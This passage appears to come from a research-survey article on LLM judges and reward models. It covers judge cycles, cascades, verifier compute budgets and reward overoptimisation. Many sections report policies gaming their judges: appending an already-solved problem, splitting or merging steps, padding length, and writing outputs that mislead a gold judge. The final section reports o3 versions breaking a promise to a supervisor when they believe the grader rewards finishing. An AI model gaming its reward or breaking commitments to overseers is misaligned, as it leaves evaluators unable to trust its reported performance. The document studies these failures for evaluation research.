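*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare three models' answers to the same prompts and looked for cycles, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models were similar in ability.

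Position bias caused some of the cycles, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced them on prompts where swapping the answers never changed its preferences. Asking for written reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Both judges are now old, and models trained to reason may behave differently.

Cycles make it risky to rank models by how often they beat one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. When they instead compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. For 20 models, comparing every pair takes 190 pairings instead of 19, but a tournament that mostly matches models of similar strength did nearly as well with fewer.

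## Cheap classifiers against judges that write out their reasons

Decision models write no analysis, so they are very cheap to run. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and the Decider with three language models that reason before each verdict: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All three are from their makers' faster, lower-priced ranges.

### Nine panels of human ratings

Every judge made the same 5,003 judgments, each about one criterion for one text. The texts came from seven public benchmarks with human ratings, which the researchers arranged into nine panels. On two panels, the judge decided whether a text met a criterion, such as whether a chemistry answer made a required point. On the other seven, it rated a quality such as an essay's grammar, usually by picking one of three to five levels. A rating counted as correct only if it matched the human raters' average,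 rounded to the nearest level.

All the judges read the same wording of each criterion, without examples. The decision models judged whole rubrics at once, while the language models judged one criterion at a time in the main runs and whole rubrics in a second set. The main runs gave these shares of correct verdicts:

| Panel | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | One human rater against the others |
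|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | – |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | – |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
| FED-Turn (single chat replies) | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| FED-Dialogue (whole chats) | 48.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
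| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | – |
| LFQA (long answers) | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| USR-TC (chats about facts) | 62.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| USR-PC (chats in a persona) | 56.4% | 57.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

Three language models on nine panels make 27 comparisons for each decision model:

| Result for the decision model | Jev | Decider |
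|---|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate | 4 | 8 |
| Significantly less accurate | 4 | 5 |
| No significant difference, and within five points | 8 | 5 |
| Too uncertain to tell | 11 | 9 |

When the language models read whole rubrics, Jev was significantly behind in three comparisons and the Decider in six. Neither decision model was significantly behind in more than 6 of 27 comparisons in either setup. This does not show that they are as good as the language models, because many comparisons were inconclusive and one panel had only 25 dialogues. Across both setups, Jev was significantly behind in four comparisons, all on panels with graded levels and three of them against Gemini.

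The experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because no language model ran with its reasoning off and the two kinds of judge had different training. Few of the criteria require a chain of steps, and written reasoning helped most on tasks that did in the earlier experiments. The results do fit the prediction that simple scores are competitive on questions of taste and style.

The difference in cost was much clearer:

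| Judge | Cost of all nine panels | Compared with Jev | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 1 | 29 seconds |
| Luna | $1.84 | 29 times | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek | $4.18 | 66 times | 105 minutes |
| Gemini | $20.59 | 325 times | 16 minutes |

Across both setups, the language models cost between 16 times as much as a decision model (Luna reading whole rubrics, compared with Jev) and 357 times as much (Gemini judging one criterion at a time, compared with the Decider). Gemini's input tokens cost about 18 times as much as Jev's, and it reads the text again for every criterion. Its reasoning and explanations made up 60% of its bill, while Jev's output is free.

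### When a constant guess wins

On HelpSteer2, the judges rated replies from AI assistants on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Always guessing the most common level for each quality would have been right 60.0% of the time. That is more accurate than Jev and all three language models, although the lead over Gemini could be chance. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the guesses using the same labels they scored them on, which gave the guesses a small advantage. Constant guesses give every reply the same ratings, so they can't be used to choose between replies.

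The labels explain part of this result. The correctness criterion requires checking the facts, but the human scores for correctness correlated at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness. A judge that follows the written criterion will therefore often disagree with the human label. The Decider's 63.1% was not significantly better than the constant guess, and its training data included HelpSteer2 ratings.

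The learners' essays also show how much ratings depend on what the raters know. The grammar scale runs from errors "throughout" to "few or no errors", without defining how many errors count as "some". The human raters had trained on essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12 who were learning English, so they probably judged errors against what such pupils usually write. Jev and the language models were much harsher. Adding one level to all their ratings would have raised their accuracy to between 47% and 60%, about as high as a human rater's. The Decider did not need this correction, and nothing Perplexity has disclosed about its training explains why.

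### The same mistakes

Despite their different designs, the judges often made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded panels, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. On the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of their verdicts repeated the wrong answer.

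Judges would repeat some of each other's errors even if those errors were independent. Suppose Jev rates an essay's grammar at level 2 when the label is 3. If Gemini gives a 2 to half of the other essays with that label, it has a 50% chance of matching Jev's answer by coincidence. Averaged over all the cases, the expected rate of repetition is 50.3% for Jev's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's, and the actual rates were nearly twice as high.

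The language models were less likely to repeat Jev's errors when its confidence was low. Across all of Jev's errors on the graded panels, they repeated 29% of those in its lowest confidence band and 85% of those in its highest.

Some of these shared mistakes may be faults in the labels. Raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident errors from panels with several raters. In another case, two of three raters gave the top score for factual accuracy to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply, and every judge marked it down. But doubtful labels can't explain all the shared mistakes. On HealthBench, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors that the researchers examined, and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected if their answers were independent of Jev's.

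The judges may also have been trained on similar data. A larger model related to Luna labelled some of the Decider's training examples, and Jev's training data is not public.

Language models share errors with each other too, and a standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of them is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their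 errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the majority.

More accurate models do not necessarily have more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model that were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, and found a correlation of 0.56 among their errors. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small models were wrong much more often. The three leading models alone reached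 93.3%.

### Passing doubtful cases to a second judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to an expensive one. Suppose the cheap judge sees 1,000 cases and passes on the 200 where it is least confident, 80 of which it would have gotten wrong. If the expensive judge repeats 70 of those errors, it can correct at most 10, so accuracy rises by at most one percentage point. The gain is smaller if the expensive judge also gets wrong some of the 120 cases the cheap judge would have gotten right.

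In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the second judges did better than this on cases where Jev had low confidence, because they repeated fewer of its errors. On HelpSteer2, Jev passed 159 of 352 cases to Gemini, which was right on 53% of them, compared with 40% for Jev. This made the cascade about six percentage points more accurate than Jev alone.

But a developer who wants the highest accuracy could simply have used Gemini for everything. On the cases that Jev passes on, the cascade gives Gemini's own verdict, so the two can differ only on the cases that Jev keeps:

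gain over the second judge = share of cases kept × (first judge's accuracy on them − second judge's accuracy on them)

Jev kept 193 HelpSteer2 cases. It alone was right on 14 of them, and Gemini alone was right on 12. The net gain was two cases out of 352, or 0.6 points. Other panels gave similar results:

| Panel | Cases kept by Jev | Only Jev right | Only Gemini right | All cases | Gain over Gemini alone |
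|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 193 | 14 | 12 | 352 | 0.6 points |
| USR-PC | 214 | 10 | 6 | 299 | 1.3 points |
| HealthBench | 270 | 18 | 10 | 406 | 2.0 points |
| HealthBench, high reasoning effort | 270 | 15 | 4 | 406 | 2.7 points |

The gain in the last row, 11 cases, is the largest that any cascade achieved over the best single judge with these lower-priced language models. It is also optimistic, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same cases they scored. When they chose it on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, the gain was 2.4 points. With this stricter method, Jev's cascades in the main runs were less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine panels.

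Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points because the Decider was already the best single judge on six panels, so passing cases on to another judge added little.

On seven of the nine panels, a cascade starting with Jev roughly matched the best language model for less than half its cost. On HealthBench, it cost 16% as much and was half a point less accurate. The savings were smaller when the language models read whole rubrics, and only four panels came in below half the cost. The router that switched reasoning on and off also saved computation without adding much accuracy.

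### More reasoning and costlier models

A stronger second judge might make fewer of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tried raising the language models' reasoning effort from the default to high, and also tried replacing each model with a costlier one from the same company (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

| Change from the main runs | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
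| High effort: accuracy | 0.0 points | +0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| High effort: cost at fixed prices | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Costlier model: accuracy | +2.1 points | −1.8 points | +3.4 points |
| Costlier model: accuracy without the essays | +0.5 points | −1.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Costlier model: cost at list prices | 8.0 times | 3.0 times | 3.5 times |

High effort barely changed overall accuracy. The costlier models' gains came mostly from the learners' essays, which the cheaper models had judged far too harshly. A stronger model might still do better, because Google's and DeepSeek's costlier models are older than the cheaper ones they replaced, and the researchers did not test OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

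Neither high effort nor costlier models removed the shared errors. The language models repeated 97% of Jev's most confident errors at high effort, and the costlier models repeated 95%. On HelpSteer2, the best cascade with a costlier model as second judge beat the best costlier model alone by 3.7 points, but the cheaper Gemini was more accurate than either. No cascade with a costlier model beat the best single judge, regardless of price, by more than 1.7 points.

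### Choosing among sampled solutions

When a judge's task is to pick the best of several solutions, a developer can use the money saved with a cheaper judge to sample more solutions.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared two judges on competition mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote up to 128 solutions to each problem. The first judge, which they call a discriminative verifier, is a scalar reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that they trained to score right solutions above wrong ones. The second, Heimdall, is a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters, which they call a generative verifier.

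There are several ways to use the scores. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the loan problem from earlier. Three get the correct £669, four make the same mistake as Answer B and get £700, and one gets £731 by subtracting all the payments at the end. With invented scores, the results might be:

| Final answer | Solutions | Score of each | Total score | Average score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
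| £669 (correct) | 3 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.54 |
| £700 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.09 |
| £731 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

A majority vote ignores the scores and picks £700. Best-of-n sampling takes the single highest score and picks £731. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each final answer and picks £669. The last column also leads to £669. It takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few solutions:

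penalty = 0.5 × ln(N) / (n + 1)

N is the total number of solutions and n is the number with that answer. Both combined methods guard against a lone wrong solution that the judge overrates. With 32 solutions to each problem and the scalar model as judge, the accuracy of each method was:

| How the final answer was chosen | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
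| One solution, no choice | 51.9% | 67.0% | 56.9% |
| Highest single score | 60.8% | 79.1% | 63.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 83.4% | 63.5% |
| Weighted vote | 68.8% | 85.6% | 65.0% |
| Average score with penalty | 69.1% | 85.5% | 65.6% |

In mathematics, the scalar model's scores alone did worse than a majority vote with no judge. Combining the scores with the vote added about two points. Scoring the solutions took 2.0% as much computation as writing them, while checking them once with Heimdall took over 150% as much. Some of that difference comes from Heimdall's size, but a scalar model of the same size would still use much less computation because it writes nothing.

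Montgomery and colleagues then gave both methods the same total compute budget for writing and judging solutions, and combined each judge's scores with the vote. When Heimdall checked each solution twice, its best setting, the scalar method was more accurate on AIME 2025 up to a budget of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and Heimdall was more accurate beyond that. When Heimdall checked each solution only once, the scalar method was more accurate at every budget tested.

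Their cost figures show why. At the crossover, the budget allows about 34 solutions with the scalar model, but only 8 or 9 with Heimdall. A judge can pick a correct solution only if the generating model has written one. If that model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution among N attempts is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 34% for 8 attempts and 83% for 34.

Heimdall overtook the scalar method when each had 22.5 minutes on one graphics processor. The scalar method's largest reported lead was 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, when Heimdall had time for only one or two solutions and the scalar method could handle 16. With about two more minutes, Heimdall could handle four, and the lead fell to 2.8 points. The crossover time would differ for other models and problems.

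### Why the order changes

With a larger budget, there is usually a correct solution among the candidates, and the judge's mistakes become the main problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a simple case in which the judge accepts or rejects each solution and the system submits one of the accepted solutions at random:

chance of success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

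Here s is the chance that the judge accepts a solution, and a is the chance that a solution is both right and accepted. As N grows, the second part approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches a / s, the share of accepted solutions that are right. More solutions can't raise it above that share.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts. A cheap judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so a is 0.18, s is 0.26 and the limit is 69%. A reasoning judge also accepts 90% of right solutions but only 5% of wrong ones, which raises the limit to 82%. It also makes each solution four times as expensive, which is about the ratio in the mathematics experiment.

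| Budget, in cheaply judged solutions | Success with the cheap judge | Solutions the reasoning judge can check | Success with the reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 1 | 18% |
| 8 | 63% | 2 | 32% |
| 16 | 69% | 4 | 52% |
| 32 | 69% | 8 | 71% |
| 64 | 69% | 16 | 80% |

The cheap judge is better until extra solutions stop helping, and then the more accurate judge overtakes it.

Extra solutions help less than the average success rate would imply, because real problems vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model solved mathematics problems on 27% of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce a correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. Extra judges have a similar limit, since about a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least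 six of eight language-model judges.

The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on the problems, the model and the judge. Iyengar estimated the error rates from a small labelled trial and used them to choose the number of solutions and checks. The results were within 0.8 points of the best possible division in every setting. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

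Sometimes it is better not to use a judge. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that checking answers to questions about videos did not help, and sometimes hurt, when a majority vote was already close to the best possible choice. In other cases, the judge did better by answering the question itself, which also took less compute because it did not have to read the candidate answers.

A score that takes little compute is more useful as a first stage when the second stage uses a different kind of evidence. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses such scores, which are unreliable, to decide which solutions should get a more demanding final check, such as running hidden tests on code or verifying a proof. Test results don't depend on how convincing a program looked to the first judge, whereas Gemini usually accepted the wrong answers that Jev had accepted.

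## Training a model against each kind of judge

A judge that supplies rewards has to stay reliable while the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers first measured this in scalar reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed ratings for far more answers than they could pay people to provide, so they used a 6-billion-parameter scalar reward model as the "gold" judge in place of human raters. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller scalar models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a policy against each one.

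### How the reward and the gold score separate

As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose, peaked and fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, where a simple formula fits the gold score:

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The expression under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far picking the best of n answers shifts the output from what the policy normally writes. The number α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the gains. A gold score of 0 is the policy's starting average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

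The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 answers:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Results for single questions are less regular. A small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When it had 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado. It scored that answer much higher than "A sponge", while the gold judge scored it much lower.

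Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward is the gold score plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25. Each extra point of reward then adds 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, points of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the reward but doesn't fall.

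Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization against the reward model but did not exploit it more. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original policy had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. All these results describe the gap between the reward model and the gold judge whose labels it learned from. The experiment can't detect where the gold judge itself differs from people.

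### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

Liu and colleagues used the same design to compare direct and reasoning judges. They trained Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 answers scored by their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. The direct judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. They then used each judge's scores as rewards to train three policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

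On a fixed set of 738 answers, the trained direct and reasoning judges agreed closely with the gold judge. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for the largest direct judge, 0.89 for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Someone choosing a judge by this test would have ranked the largest direct judge above the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

Most policies trained with direct judges eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores collapsed. Larger direct judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to have this effect.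 The gold judge's scores for its policies peaked higher and fell less than with the direct judge of the same size, but they still fell.

Liu and colleagues then varied the judges to find out what made the difference:

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Agreement with the gold judge | What the gold judge's scores did in training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 0.88 | Rose, then collapsed |
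| Direct, 14 billion, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, about 982 tokens of analysis | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, about 200 tokens | 0.86 | Mixed, and lower on average than with 982 tokens |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, about 43 tokens | 0.80 | Worse than with 200 tokens |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, never shown the gold judge's analyses | 0.86 | Never reached a high level |

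The gold judge wrote a separate rubric for each prompt. The rubrics raised an untrained direct judge's agreement with the gold judge from 0.42 to 0.61 and helped a trained direct judge slightly. With rubrics, the trained direct judge agreed with the gold judge at least as well as any reasoning judge did, but policies still exploited it. A list of criteria therefore did not replace the reasoning judges' analysis, and policies can exploit rubric totals too.

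Longer analyses gave better results, but the judge that wrote 43 tokens had also learned from fewer examples, about 125,000, and was less accurate to begin with.

The last row of the table matters most. The successful reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written analyses, and reinforcement learning afterwards mainly taught them to finish in the right format. When Liu and colleagues trained judges with reinforcement learning alone, policies exploited them much as they had exploited the direct judges, even though an 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with the gold judge as well as the successful 4-billion-parameter judge did. Written reasoning alone was therefore not enough, and an ordinary Qwen3 model, prompted to reason but not trained as a judge, also improved the policies very little.

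Pairwise judging, where each answer was rewarded for its wins within its group, gave the same pattern. After training, the direct judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs, and the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%. The gold judge came to favor the policy trained against the reasoning judge and to disfavor the one trained against the direct judge. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores, so Liu and colleagues tried only one size of judge and one policy.

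### The gold judge was wrong too

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that its high scores came from outputs that misled the gold judge, not from better answers. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to prevent this, but none of the changes worked.

The same outputs also misled a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. In creative writing, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, close to the 92% of OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model. On the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts, the same policy scored only 39%, but the policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 86%, almost level with o3. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did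 much worse on this benchmark.

Policies therefore exploited both kinds of judge. The gold judge's scores exposed this with the direct judges, with the smallest reasoning judge and with the reasoning judges that had never seen its analyses. They failed to expose it with the larger reasoning judges that had learned from its long analyses. An invented example with scores from 0 to 9 shows how this can happen:

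| Answer | Direct judge | Reasoning judge | Gold judge | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest attempt | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One that exploits a flaw of the direct judge | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One that exploits a flaw shared by the reasoning and gold judges | 5 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Training against the direct judge produces the second answer, which the gold judge scores 2. Training against the reasoning judge produces the third, which the gold judge scores 9 even though it is just as bad.

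The successful reasoning judges were likely to share the gold judge's flaws because they had been trained on its analyses. Liu and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that a judge learns more from detailed supervision of its reasoning than from final scores. Both explanations fit the failure of the judges trained without the analyses, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. A better test would train the judge on analyses from one company's model and have people, or at least an unrelated model, evaluate the policy. GPT-4.1 is only a partial check, since OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b.

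The reasoning judges may still have helped at first, since the slow gains in the first several hundred steps could be real improvements, made before the policies learned a strategy that scored higher. Human ratings of those early answers would show whether they had improved, but the study didn't include any.

As predicted earlier, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide for training, and policies found ways to exploit the reasoning judges. But a gold judge's scores, which were predicted to level off or fall when this happened, rose with the most successful reasoning judges.

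*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) later found the opposite ranking of the two kinds of judge, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. Policies trained against direct judges usually kept higher gold scores than those trained against reasoning judges, and larger direct judges helped further. The policies were trained with online DPO (direct preference optimisation), in which a judge picks the better of the policy's own answers and the update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The update ignores the size of the score, so it may leave less to exploit. The judges' own training may also matter, because the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, which by itself had also produced exploitable judges for Liu and colleagues. In some cases a half-trained judge gave better rewards than the finished one, which is another reason not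 to choose a judge by its final test accuracy.

### A scalar judge of empathy

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a scalar reward model with a reasoning judge while training an emotional-support chatbot. Both learned from the same preferences. The scalar model, with 72 billion parameters, chose the better reply in 98.0% of familiar test pairs and 78.3% of unfamiliar ones. The reasoning judge, with 32 billion, scored 93.3% and 69.0%, but it got credit for a pair only if it chose the better reply whichever one came first.

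Within a few steps, the policy began exploiting the more accurate scalar model by writing longer replies, until they hit the maximum length regardless of content. The preferred replies in the training data were usually the longer ones, so the scalar model had learned to favour length itself. With the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily without runaway growth in length.

The two runs differed in more than the written analysis. The reasoning judge compared each reply with a reference reply and gave a reward of 1 or 0, while the scalar model gave its raw score. The policy trained with the reasoning judge also had a second reward, for sounding human. When the researchers made the scalar model compare replies with a reference too, the exploitation began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000. Rounding the scalar model's rewards to 1 or 0 also delayed it. Part of the reasoning judge's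 advantage therefore came from how its verdicts became rewards, as with the win counts in *RRC*.

Reasoning judges in the same project could fail as well. For the second reward, the researchers trained two judges to tell human messages from machine-written ones. One saw only the message, and the other also saw the conversation before it. The researchers had collected examples of outputs that had fooled earlier judges, and tested both on them:

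| Judge of human-sounding messages | Ordinary test | Outputs that had fooled earlier judges | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the message | 90.8% | 90.6% | Severe reward hacking |
| Also sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |

The first judge was far better at recognising known tricks, but the policy learned a new one, writing natural-sounding messages that made little sense in the conversation. A test made of past exploits can't include exploits that a policy hasn't discovered yet.

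*Echo-N1* also provides no independent check on its more successful run. A steady reward and normal length rule out one obvious kind of exploitation, but they don't show that the replies became kinder or more helpful. The finished chatbot beat the model it started from in 80% of comparisons, but a language model picked the winners.

### Mathematics, where the answers are known

In mathematics, an answer key can replace both the gold judge and human raters. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to check solutions without showing them the key. One judge marked each step as correct or incorrect and then gave a final verdict. Another also explained its decision on every step, which makes it a reasoning judge. Both had 14 billion parameters. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model against each judge's final verdicts.

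| Reward | Judge's score for finding errors | Policy's average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 34.5% |
| Answer key | – | 43.9% |
| Judge that marks steps without explaining | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Judge that explains each mark | 65.7 | 47.4% |

The judge that explained its marks was slightly worse at finding errors in a fixed set of solutions than the judge that marked steps without explaining, but it trained a better policy. A third judge, which gave only a final verdict, did about as well as the one that marked steps without explaining. These results are better evidence for reasoning than the gold scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the policies were scored against an answer key, where a policy can only score higher by getting more answers right.

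The reasoning judge did better than using the answer key as the reward. This is possible because a key also rewards solutions that reach the right number through bad steps, which a judge may reject. But the margin is small, just one problem out of 30 on one of the tests. Useful rewards in mathematics also don't require reasoning, since the decision model in RLCDR nearly matched an answer key without writing anything.

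These gains depended on strict format rules. Before Rahman and colleagues added them, the policy learned to add a different problem, which it had already solved, after its answer. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while the policy's test accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by rejecting any solution with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

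Rewards for individual steps led to two more exploits. When the reward included the share of steps marked correct, the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps. With another formula, it put the whole solution into one step, because a single correct step earned a perfect score.

The researchers also tried a reward with no judge, in which a solution scored well if it matched the policy's most common answer. This worked about as well as the key for 150 rounds. Then the policy began to give identical wrong answers, which earned the maximum reward.

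Each of these failures showed up quickly because the tasks had an answer key. If a policy wrote condolence letters instead, its reward could rise in the same way while the letters got worse, without a falling test score to show the decline.

### Weak points in eight scalar models

Developers can also test a judge for flaws before a policy learns to exploit them. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scalar reward models on 967 pairs of answers covering 13 kinds of flaw. About half of the pairs concern law and compliance. For these, two lawyers prepared good answers, and a language model rewrote each to introduce a single flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The labels therefore have human support, unlike a gold judge's.

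The models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs overall, but five of the eight did worse than guessing on at least one kind of flaw. The lowest result was 21%, for a 3-billion-parameter model on pairs where the flawed answer had its caveats removed. A policy trained against that model could easily raise its score by overstating its certainty. Size helped only a little, since the model with 20 billion parameters came third, behind models with 3 and 8 billion.

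Some of these flaws are easy to repair in a scalar model because its final layer is simple. The researchers took pairs of answers where the model had preferred the faulty one and calculated how its hidden state differed between the two. They then reduced the final layer's sensitivity to that difference, without retraining the model.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, for accuracy and polish, and the final layer weights them at 1 and 0.8. A good answer with accuracy 3 and polish 1 scores 3.8, while a faulty one with accuracy 2 and polish 3 scores 4.4. Subtracting the good answer's hidden state from the faulty one's gives (−1, 2). Removing the part of the weights that points in this direction changes them to 1.12 and 0.56, and both answers then score 3.92. A correction 1.25 times as strong changes the weights to 1.15 and 0.5, so the good answer scores 3.95 and the faulty one 3.80.

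In the experiment, such edits raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21 percentage points on average. But the researchers did not train a policy against any of the models, before or after the repair, so a policy trained against a repaired model might still exploit another flaw. They also did not test reasoning judges on these pairs, so it is unknown whether written analysis would have caught more of the flaws.

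### Policies that learn what their grader wants

A policy can learn to exploit a judge by trial and error, even if it has no representation of the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their formulas might break down once models could. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which would be a step toward deliberate manipulation.

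The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. They did not put this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

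Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The share that broke it was:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

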